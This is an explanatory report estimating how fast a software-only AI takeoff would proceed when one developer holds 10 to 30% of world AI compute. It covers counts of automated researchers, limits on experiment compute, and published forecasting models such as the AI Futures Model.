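# Software-only AI takeoff speed on one developer's share of world compute

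## What is a software-only takeoff, and how much of the world's compute would one developer have?

A software-only takeoff, also called a software intelligence explosion, is a period of rapid AI progress in which AI systems improve the algorithms and data behind AI while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. Forecasters care about it because chip factories and data centers take years to build, whereas a company can run a better algorithm on the chips it already has. If better software alone could take AI from human-level research to abilities far beyond any person's, the transition might take months. How many months depends partly on how many chips the automated researchers have to work with. A calculation can go wrong by assuming they have every AI chip in the world, when a single leading company has perhaps 10 to 30% of them.

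### The feedback loop

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, traces AI progress to two sources, more computing power ("compute") and better software. GPT-3, for example, was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, and the extra compute turned a program that mostly babbled into one that could hold a conversation and translate. Software here means everything except the hardware, including the design of the neural network, the training algorithm, the data, and the "scaffolding" of tools and prompts that turns a model into an agent.

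Once AI can do the work of software researchers, each improvement can help produce the next. An AI system finds a better way to train models, and the lab uses that method to train a new model on the same chips. The new model is a better researcher, so it can find the next improvement sooner, and the lab trains again. This cycle can continue without new chips. Progress won't necessarily speed up, though, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and each further gain takes more work.

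Software has improved quickly even with humans in charge. Forethought estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves about every six months, a compromise between an eight-month figure for training models and a roughly four-month figure for running them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It reports that the training compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is one halving about every nine months, close to Forethought's eight-month figure for training.

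Forethought acknowledges that holding chips fixed is a simplification. According to *AI scaling*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it grows by about 25% in three months, so a calculation with fixed chips is fairly safe for a takeoff of that length but poor for one that lasts two years.

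### What the chips do inside a lab

AI research uses compute in three ways. It runs the automated researchers, each copy of which occupies chips while it works. It runs experiments, in which researchers train and test models to see whether an idea works. It also trains the new models that result from this research. Cunningham and colleagues call these inference, experimental and training compute, and treat a shortage of any one of them as a possible bottleneck. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there would be no experiments worth running.

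Outsiders know little about how labs divide their chips among these jobs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among the things the public should be able to see. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that research and serving customers each took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

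A lab with a smaller share of the world's chips has less compute for all three jobs. If a lab has a fifth of world compute and divides it the same way a lab with all of it would, it runs about a fifth as many AI researchers, has a fifth as much compute for experiments, and trains its next model on a fifth as much compute. The lab can move chips between jobs or take them away from customers, but each chip can do only one job at a time. Having fewer researchers and experiments slows the search for better software, and a smaller training run produces a weaker model from the same software.

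### From research to capability

Software efficiency, written S, is how much capability a unit of training compute yields, relative to some base year. Models of takeoff commonly assume that it obeys this law:

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β

R is research effort, the combined input of researchers, their judgment and their experiments. The difficulty exponent β sets how fast gains get harder as software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate that the same effort produces, so a lab must double its effort to keep its pace. If β is 2, it must quadruple its effort. If β is 0, past discoveries don't make new ones harder, and steady effort gives steady exponential growth.

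The law comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, which Cunningham and colleagues start from. They write it as Ȧ = L^λ A^(1−β), where A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is its rate of change, L is research labor, and λ measures how much additional workers contribute. Dividing both sides by A gives the form above, with L^λ as the research effort.

Modelers who use the same law can disagree about what belongs in R. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the only input is compute for experiments. This rules out a software-only takeoff, because with chips fixed, R never rises and the growth rate falls as S climbs. A software-only takeoff is possible only in a model where better AI raises R while the chips stay the same. Progress then speeds up only if R outgrows S^β, a condition that Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence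 explosion be?* expresses as a parameter r greater than 1.

Under the law, the growth rate at any given level of software is proportional to research effort, so a lab that always has half the effort of another takes twice as long to make the same software gains. How much a small compute share slows a lab therefore depends largely on how far research effort falls when compute falls, and the law does not imply that the two fall in proportion.

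Forecasters multiply software efficiency by training compute to get effective compute, a single-number measure of capability. A lab that doubles its software efficiency on the same chips counts as having doubled its training compute, and a lab that trains on a fifth of the compute needs software five times as efficient to get an equally capable model. The measure is crude. Forethought points out that turning GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT made it far more useful without making it more efficient in any obvious sense, and that gains of this kind may make up most of software progress.

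The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses effective compute to predict when AI will reach a series of capability milestones, four of which matter here. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) estimates the amount needed by extrapolating the coding "time horizon" measured by METR, an evaluation organization. The time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete, based on how long the task takes a person.

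- An Automated Coder can do all of an AI project's coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) turns this into a test of preference: the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all AI research and development, which makes human researchers obsolete. Beyond coding, it needs "research taste" equal to that of the best human researcher, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.
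- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An Artificial Superintelligence is further above the best humans than the best humans are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are defined by research work, which the model is meant to track. The other two milestones concern general ability, and the modelers call their conversion from research skill to general skill very rough. Takeoff speed is measured by the calendar time between milestones. One of the project's forecasters used the model to estimate a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, then raised it to 30% based on judgment. Those odds allow for growth in the project's own compute, so they cover more than a software-only takeoff.

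### How many chips one developer has

The usual unit for comparing chip fleets is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts other chips by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak rates are paper specifications, and real performance can differ.

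By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were operating if chips enter use one quarter after sale, and about 12 million if the delay is two quarters. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, which favors the larger estimate. But chip sellers may book a sale before the cloud company takes delivery, which would lengthen the delay and favor the smaller one.

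Epoch compared that total with OpenAI's 1.7 million and put OpenAI's share at 10 to 15% of operational compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20%, and the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half. In September 2026 Epoch published fuller estimates, also for December 2025. The shares below are its median estimates divided by the two operational totals.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
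|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |

The five medians add up to 38% of the larger total and 51% of the smaller one, so the claim that the leaders had under half holds unless installation was slow.

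OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the leading three. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the institute converted that power into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud bill is close, at 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo to investors from OpenAI, a competitor, though it is consistent with Epoch's estimates for the data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. DeepMind's figure is the least certain because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips.

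Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but it rents out much of that to cloud customers and uses some of the rest for products such as ad recommendations, so ownership has to be distinguished from use. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and counting those chips might raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter. Epoch leaves them out, which is sensible here because OpenAI probably could not have used them for research instead.

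### Why 10 to 30%

The leading developers' shares appear to be growing. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If OpenAI's share keeps growing by a third each year, as those figures imply, it would rise from 11% at the end of 2025 to 20% in about two years and 30% in about three and a half. One forecaster in the AI Futures Project's update expects the Automated Coder in mid-2028, when OpenAI would hold about 22% on this extrapolation.

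Evidence from late 2026 points the same way. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that OpenAI's spending is tripling annually. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips is growing only about 2.5-fold a year. Spending is an imperfect measure of chips because rental prices also change, but price changes alone are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. That would give the larger of the two more than a quarter of the total.

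A 10% share represents the biggest lab at the end of 2025, 20% a leader around 2028 if recent growth continues, and 30% a more concentrated industry. If Google gave DeepMind every chip it owns, DeepMind would have about 25%. These shares overstate the compute available for research if the lab keeps serving customers. A lab with 10% of the world's compute would do research on only 5% if it used half of its chips to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025.

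A calculation that uses the world total therefore assumes ten times too much compute for a lab with a 10% share, five times too much at 20%, and a little over three times too much at 30%. If the speed of progress were proportional to compute, a takeoff calculated to take six months would take five years at a 10% share. If progress depended only on ideas, it would still take six months.

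## How many automated researchers could one developer run?

The software feedback loop is powerful because, once an AI can do a researcher's work, a lab can run thousands or millions of copies of it. The lab's chips limit the number of copies. How much a small share of the world's chips slows the loop depends on how many copies the lab could otherwise run.

### Counting the copies

The count multiplies four quantities and divides by a fifth:

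copies = W × s × f × T ÷ h

W is the world's operating AI compute in H100-equivalents, s is the lab's share of it, and f is the fraction of the lab's chips that run researchers. Each chip produces T tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, and one copy needs h tokens per second to work at human speed. If W is 16 million, the estimate for the end of 2025, a lab with a 30%, 20% or 10% share has the equivalent of 4.8, 3.2 or 1.6 million H100s.

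For f, Dean (2025) predicted in *Compute Forecast* that a leading AI company would use 3% of its chips to run AI researchers in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 6% in 2027. Dean did not expect larger shares because a larger staff of AIs would run short of compute for experiments. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic gave 12% of its research compute to AI-driven research. This is compatible with the forecast, since it would be about 6% of all Anthropic's compute if the company, like OpenAI, uses about half its chips for research.

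Throughput, T, depends on the model and on how much text each request contains. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates it for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Based on the hardware specifications, one rack could produce about 640,000 tokens per second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Epoch lowered this to 400,000 after checking its formulas against 111 real runs of the model's previous version. That is about 5,600 tokens per second per chip, or 2,200 per H100-equivalent, since a GB200 has roughly 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

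Chips produce far fewer tokens per second when requests are long. Epoch estimated that the world's GB200 and newer GB300 chips, about 8 million H100-equivalents, could produce 20 billion tokens per second on the short requests, 6 billion when each input is 25,000 tokens long, and 500 million when it is 128,000. Per H100-equivalent, that is 2,500, 750 and about 60 tokens per second. An AI researcher reads long codebases and experiment logs, so the lower figures are closer to its work. But they may be too low, because Epoch assumes that every request reads its whole input from scratch, and an agent that keeps its context in memory can skip most of that reading.

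An estimate based on OpenAI's operations falls in between. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, puts OpenAI's fleet for running models at 480,000 H100-equivalents and the output of GPT-5 at about 19 trillion tokens a day, or 460 per second per chip. To estimate the output, Epoch combined a calculation from the chips with one from ChatGPT's message traffic. It assumed that OpenAI achieved 5 to 30% of the chips' peak speed. A lab could probably get closer to peak speed with its own AI researchers, because they always have work waiting.

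Epoch converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words per minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 per second. The second uses the 100,000 to a million tokens that GPT-5 used on software tasks that take a person an hour, which is 28 to 280 tokens per second. The first method assumes that a GPT-5 token is equivalent to a token of human thought, which Epoch doubts. The second measures finished work, but only on tasks that AI can already do. Combining the two gave Epoch a median of 7 million "digital workers" for OpenAI, which implies about 94 tokens per second for each.

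The table sets f at 6% in every case. The low case combines the lowest throughput, 60 tokens per second per chip, with the highest token use, 280 tokens per second per copy. The middle case uses 460 and 94, and the high case uses 2,500 and 8.3.

| | World total | 30% share | 20% share | 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips running researchers | 960,000 | 288,000 | 192,000 | 96,000 |
| Copies, low case | 206,000 | 62,000 | 41,000 | 21,000 |
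| Copies, middle case | 4.7 million | 1.4 million | 940,000 | 470,000 |
| Copies, high case | 289 million | 87 million | 58 million | 29 million |

In the middle case for a lab with 10% of world compute, 96,000 chips produce 44 million tokens per second, enough to run 470,000 copies at 94 tokens per second each. Each copy works around the clock, so it does the work of three people on eight-hour days. Epoch's figure of 7 million workers includes this factor of three.

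The high case is about 1,400 times the low one, so uncertainty about tokens matters far more than a tenfold difference in share of compute. Both extremes are unlikely, since each requires every estimate to be wrong in the same direction, but Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI is nearly as wide, from 400,000 to 300 million workers. Some forecasters use a cruder method that supports the low case, dividing a lab's compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain. Epoch found that this gives about 100,000 workers on OpenAI's 480,000 chips, or 0.2 per chip, almost exactly the low case's ratio.

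Along each row, only the share changes, so the number of researchers is proportional to it. The smaller lab's copies start out just as good, because a lab can run the same trained model on a thousand chips or a million, and each copy produces tokens just as quickly. But with fewer researchers, the smaller lab finds improvements later, so it takes longer to make its copies faster, more capable and less compute-intensive.

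A lab can also make up for a small share by raising f. OpenAI used about 44% of its compute to run models in late 2025. If a lab with a 10% share stopped serving customers and used that fraction of its compute for AI researchers instead, it would have 704,000 chips running them. That is nearly three quarters of the number from the world-total calculation at f = 6%, and the lab would not have to take chips from training or experiments. But it would lose most of its revenue, which it needs to rent the chips.

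### What the published forecasts assumed

Two of the best-known counts already describe a single lab. One comes from Eth and Davidson's Forethought report on whether automated research would cause a software intelligence explosion. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a lab that has just finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that, with early-2025 hardware, those chips could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second. Because labs keep training larger models, they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years, provided that labs used efficiency gains to run more copies instead of faster ones.

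They compared this with the perhaps hundreds of thousands of people doing AI software research worldwide, few of whom work on the most advanced models, and concluded that AI would soon supply orders of magnitude more research labor than humans do. The shortcut avoids the error of using world compute because it starts from one lab's training chips, but it is still generous because it leaves none of those chips for the next training run. Dean expected training to take 40% of a leading company's compute in 2025, about seven times the share he assigned to AI researchers in 2027.

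Dean wrote the forecast as a supplement to *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. He projected that world compute would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, and that the leading company's share would rise from about 5% to 15–20%. In the last quarter of 2027, that company would average 15 million chips. It would give 35% of them to experiments, 22% to generating training data, 20% to training runs, 13% to customers, 6% to AI researchers and 4% to monitoring.

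Dean forecast 300,000 copies for the first quarter of 2027, each producing 230 tokens per second. He put that speed at about 20 times human thinking, which makes the copies equal to 6 million at human speed. That is well above the middle case for a 20% share, because Dean's company has more chips than that case assumes and he treats tokens as thoughts, as in the more generous of Epoch's two methods. For the last quarter, he forecast 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, which his summary rounds up to about a million copies at 50 times human speed. Both numbers rise partly because the company gets more chips and partly because Dean expected better algorithms to shrink the model from ten trillion parameters to two trillion while making it smarter.

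Dean's chip counts are a better guide than his dates. He expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch counts about 20 million sold. He gave the leading company a 9% share, and OpenAI's 1.74 million chips are 9% of the chips sold. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found compute growth mostly on pace but AI's contribution to research behind schedule, with overall progress at 58 to 66% of the scenario's rate. At 65%, the takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the scenario's model, puts full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortens the project's forecasts only slightly.

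### Many copies or fast ones

A lab can use the same chips to run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. To produce each token, a chip loads the model's weights from memory, along with a record of what the copy has read so far. When a chip serves many copies at once, it loads the weights once for all of them, so it produces more tokens in total, but each copy waits longer for its next one. In Epoch's formulas for Kimi K2.6, total output rises until a rack serves about 870 copies on short requests, after which more copies only slow the others down. With 25,000-token inputs, the limit is 130 copies.

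Dean calculated the two extremes of the trade-off between number of copies and speed for a ten-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 specialized chips. He expected a leading company to design these chips for itself, each with 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. If every chip holds its own instance of the model and serves as many copies as fit in memory, the company gets 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If it spreads each instance over ten chips and serves only ten copies per instance, it gets 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The copies are thirty times faster, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls about fifteenfold.

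Comparing these options requires weighing the speed of copies against their number. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposes a way to do this in an *Appendix* on how algorithmic progress translates into AI labor. He treats research labor as proportional to speed multiplied by the number of copies to the power 0.7, so doubling the speed doubles the labor, while doubling the copies raises it by about 60%. The table applies this rule to Dean's extremes and to the mix he forecast for early 2027.

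| Setting, per 1,000 specialized chips | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Total tokens per second | Research labor (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many copies as fit | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million | 1 |
| Dean's forecast for early 2027 | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million | 1.5 |
| As fast as possible | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million | 0.4 |

The middle setting is best because the first fivefold gain in speed reduces total output by only about 13%, but the next sixfold gain reduces it by more than 90%. Forethought also gives speed more weight than numbers. In its later paper on the size of a software explosion, having thirty times as many researchers speeds up software progress 2.8-fold, while making each researcher think thirty times faster speeds it up 5.5-fold.

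Under Greenblatt's rule, the best balance between speed and number of copies is the same for small and large labs. If a lab has 200 of these chips instead of 1,000, the number of copies in every row falls fivefold and the ranking stays the same. The smaller lab does best by running a fifth as many copies at the same speed, which gives it 32% of the larger lab's research labor. Running the same number of copies at a fifth of the speed would give it only 20%. Dean expected labs to move further toward speed in 2028, as additional copies add less and less and new hardware arrives, but that applies to large and small labs alike.

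### Against the human workforce

Epoch put the combined staff of the frontier labs at about 10,000 in October 2025, not all of them researchers. *Counting AGIs* attributes recent progress to between thousands and tens of thousands of human researchers. Each lab employs only some of these people, so 10,000 is a high benchmark for one lab's AIs.

In the middle case, a lab with a 10% share runs 470,000 copies, 47 times the combined staff of the frontier labs. At 20% it runs 940,000, close to an example in Forethought's later paper, where a lab starts with 30,000 expert-level AIs thinking at 30 times human speed, equivalent to 900,000 at normal speed. In the low case, the 10% lab runs 21,000 copies, only about twice the industry's staff, or six times if one counts the hours the copies work at night. Eth and Davidson's claim of "orders of magnitude" holds at a 10% share in the middle case but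 not in the low one.

Labs currently run far fewer AI researchers than this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The number is low mostly because of the agents' limited ability. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents can do well on narrower problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic test in which nine agents spent a combined 800 hours on an AI safety problem, at a cost of about $18,000. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers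 had closed 23% of it in a week. The agents worked roughly ten times as many hours as the humans, so the result came from the amount of labor and does not show that an agent's hour was worth more than a person's.

The count could shrink much further if the first AI able to replace a researcher needs a lot of compute to run. Eth and Davidson suggest that an early system might match an expert only by thinking for thousands of seconds to do what the expert does in one, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. If the ratio were 3,000 to one and the chips ran at the middle case's 460 tokens per second, the world's compute would support about 18,000 expert-equivalents on the 6% allocation. A lab with 30% of the world's compute would have about 5,300, one with 20% about 3,500 and one with 10% about 1,800. In this case, a lab's share determines whether its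 AI researchers outnumber the industry's human staff.

Eth and Davidson reply that an AI which barely matches experts on the hardest research tasks will probably be far better than the experts at many others, so its total output would be higher than the ratio suggests. They add that people could concentrate on whatever the AI does worst. If AI handled 95% of the tasks, human researchers could put twenty times as much effort into the remaining 5%.

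Efficiency gains also reduce the problem over time. If the compute needed to run a given model keeps halving every six months, then after about 20 months a lab with 10% of world compute could run as many automated researchers as all the world's compute could have run at the start. With 20% it would take about 14 months, and with 30% about 10. Eth and Davidson guess that automated research would shorten the halving time to a month or two, which would cut the 10% lab's delay to between three and seven months. But they assume abundant AI researchers, which a lab would not yet have if each one took a lot of compute to run.

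## How much does a smaller compute share cut experiments?

A lab's automated researchers can propose far more experiments than its chips can run, because adding copies of the researchers doesn't add chips. How much a small share of compute slows research therefore depends on how much of the work consists of running experiments and how large those experiments have to be.

### Fewer experiments or smaller ones

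Dean forecasts that a leading company will use 35% of its compute for experiments at the end of 2027. The table applies that fraction to 16 million H100-equivalents. Its example of a very large experiment is the final training run of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 30.84 million H100-hours (Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). The medium-sized experiment runs on 100 chips for a week. Each of the last two rows assumes that the lab uses all its experiment compute for runs of one size.

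| | World total | 30% share | 20% share | 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for experiments | 5.6 million | 1.68 million | 1.12 million | 560,000 |
| H100-hours per month | 4.1 billion | 1.2 billion | 820 million | 410 million |
| Llama-sized runs per month | 133 | 40 | 27 | 13 |
| Medium-sized runs per month | 243,000 | 73,000 | 49,000 | 24,000 |

A lab with a 20% share can keep its experiments at full size and run 27 Llama-sized tests a month instead of 133, or run all 133 at a fifth of the size. Running a fifth as many experiments slows progress less than fivefold if the lab is good at ranking its ideas, because it drops the least promising ones first. Shrinking experiments slows progress only a little if small runs predict the results of large ones, but a lot if they don't.

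The number of chips per researcher is the same in every column, because the number of copies and the number of experiment chips shrink in the same proportion. In the middle case for the number of researchers, each copy has about 1.2 H100s for experiments, or 870 chip-hours a month. Nineteen copies would have to pool a month of chip time to run one medium-sized experiment. If all 10,000 employees of the frontier labs worked for the lab with a 10% share, they would have 56 chips each.

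### Throughput in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model turns this scarcity into a formula for experiment throughput, the amount of useful experimental work a lab completes per unit of time. It starts from two inputs: coding labor, L, which covers the people and AIs who write and run the experiments, and experiment compute, C. The model discounts both, since doubling either one doesn't double its usefulness. Labor counts as L to the power of about 0.5 and compute as C to the power 0.65. Throughput, X, then combines the discounted amounts, L\* and C\*:

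X = [α × C\*^ρ + (1 − α) × L\*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute. The substitution parameter ρ sets how well one input can stand in for the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes a product of powers (the Cobb-Douglas form), and more of either input always helps. Below zero the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. The model's median ρ is −0.155, which makes labor and compute mild complements. These were the defaults in December 2025. In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project changed how the model handles training and raised its estimates of research taste, but it listed no change to the throughput formula.

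When ρ is negative, raising L\* shrinks the labor term toward zero, leaving X = α^(1/ρ) × C\*, in which compute is the only input. The table shows the approach to that limit. It uses an illustrative α of 0.5 and sets throughput to 1 when both inputs are at their starting levels. It then cuts experiment compute to a fifth while holding labor constant.

| Discounted coding labor | Throughput, full compute | Throughput, a fifth of the compute | Fraction kept |
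|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 58% |
| 32 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 13 | 5.9 | 45% |
| 1 million | 43 | 17 | 39% |
| Unlimited | 88 | 31 | 35% |

The second row reflects the summer update's report that, in the model's median case, AI speeds up coding about 32-fold by the time an Automated Coder arrives. If that speedup is equivalent to 32 times the discounted labor, the smaller lab keeps about half of its throughput at the start of the takeoff. The loss grows slowly as the AI coders improve, because ρ is close to zero. In the limit, labs with 30%, 20% and 10% of world compute have 46%, 35% and 22%, respectively, of the throughput calculated from the world total. Their AI coders also run on chips, which adds a loss that the table leaves out.

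The ceiling is much less certain than the fraction a smaller lab keeps. The project's 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research runs from 2 to 201 times. The table's value of 88 falls inside that interval only because α is 0.5. In the last row, the fraction kept depends only on the exponent, 0.65.

The model calculates research effort by multiplying throughput by research taste. Two labs with equally good AIs have equal taste, so the lab with a fifth of the compute falls behind in effort by the same proportion as in throughput. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that further progress in coding automation matters less and less as experiment compute becomes the bottleneck, so taste drives the fastest takeoffs. According to the same overview, the model does not account for the possibility that a lab with vast amounts of labor could get around the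 bottleneck by moving to research that needs more thought and less compute. The project's forecaster gave this as one reason to expect a faster takeoff than the model's.

Other forecasters make different choices. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses Cobb-Douglas, so its formula has no compute ceiling. It limits labor instead, because AI never automates all the work and people must do the rest at human speed. When AI does 99% of the tasks, labor is at most 100 times as productive. By contrast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a model in which progress depends only on experiments, partly because that assumption is plausible and partly to keep the mathematics simple.

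### What four firms' spending shows

The AI Futures Project based its value for ρ on judgment and polls of researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on what AI companies bought to try to measure how well labor replaces compute. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training and research.

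Their method relies on firms choosing the cheapest mix of inputs. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a firm shifts toward compute, and the size of the shift shows how easily compute replaces people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage rise in compute per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), the AI Futures Project's ρ of −0.155 corresponds to a σ of 0.87.

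Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research inputs, in two ways. Their baseline version uses people and raw compute as the inputs and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. In the other version, compute matters only for the number of "frontier experiments" it allows. They define this number as research compute divided by the compute of the firm's main training runs, times a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

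Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their research spending. If the inputs are people and compute, firms were replacing an expensive input with a cheap one. But training runs also grew enormously, so the price of one frontier experiment rose faster than wages did. If the inputs are people and experiments, firms spent a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, which they would do only if people could not easily replace it.

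Neither estimate is solid, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they spent on research. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm and year. This assumption especially weakens the second version, because it makes the number of frontier experiments constant throughout the data. The regression also holds training compute constant, which fixes research compute too, so only headcount can vary. The estimate near zero therefore shows that headcount hardly moved with relative wages once training compute was accounted for, and it provides no direct evidence about experiments.

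The baseline estimate has a different weakness. It fell to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute. They describe the results as qualitatively similar across these checks, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies that compute and labor are complements, and it is close to the AI Futures Project's 0.87.

While people do the research, the two versions give very different losses for a lab with less compute. Suppose compute and labor start with equal weight, and the lab's compute falls to a fifth while its staff stays the same. With σ at 2.58, research effort falls to 54% of its former level, because people can make up for much of the missing compute by designing tests more carefully. With σ at zero, it falls to 20%, because the remaining compute can keep only a fifth of the staff busy.

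Automated researchers change this, because they run on the lab's chips too. Whitfill and Wu assume that doubling both researchers and experiment compute doubles research effort, apart from a penalty for working in parallel. In the baseline version, a lab with a fifth as many copies and a fifth of the experiment compute therefore has a fifth of the effort before that penalty, however easily one input replaces the other. In the frontier-experiments version, the loss depends on what the lab trains. If its main training run also shrinks fivefold, it can run as many frontier experiments as the larger lab, because each one is smaller too. If researchers are plentiful, its software then improves as fast as the larger lab's, but its model is weaker. If the lab instead trains for five times as long to match the larger lab's model, it can run only a fifth as many frontier experiments, and no number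 of extra researchers will make up the difference.

### Can small experiments find large improvements?

Researchers can study how much frontier-sized experiments matter by looking at where past improvements came from. Josephson and four colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab sorted advances in language models into two groups. Compute-independent advances help at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help large models but do little for small ones, or even hurt them.

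Researchers tested several algorithmic advances on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the full model's size. They measured each gain by how much extra compute the model would need to do as well without the advance. Three compute-independent techniques together gave about a 3.5-fold gain. For compute-dependent advances, Josephson cites gains of 10 to 50 times or more, chiefly from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, and concludes that scarce compute would hold back a software-only takeoff.

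Ryan Greenblatt disputes the study's account of past advances. The three largest it identifies are the transformer, mixture-of-experts (in which each token uses only part of the network), and multi-query attention (which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs). Greenblatt points out that all three first appeared in papers whose final runs used only about 10^19 operations, or roughly an hour on one H100. A current frontier training run uses some ten million times as much compute. The papers' researchers probably found the advances in even smaller tests. Small tests may reveal an advance even if it helps large models far more.

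Greenblatt also objects to the experiment. Its only compute-dependent technique was multi-query attention, which is meant to make models cheaper to run. The team measured how well the model predicted text, not how much it cost to run, and anyone can calculate from first principles how much memory the technique will save in a large model. So the experiment shows that three techniques work at small scale, which nobody doubts, but not whether the others need large scale.

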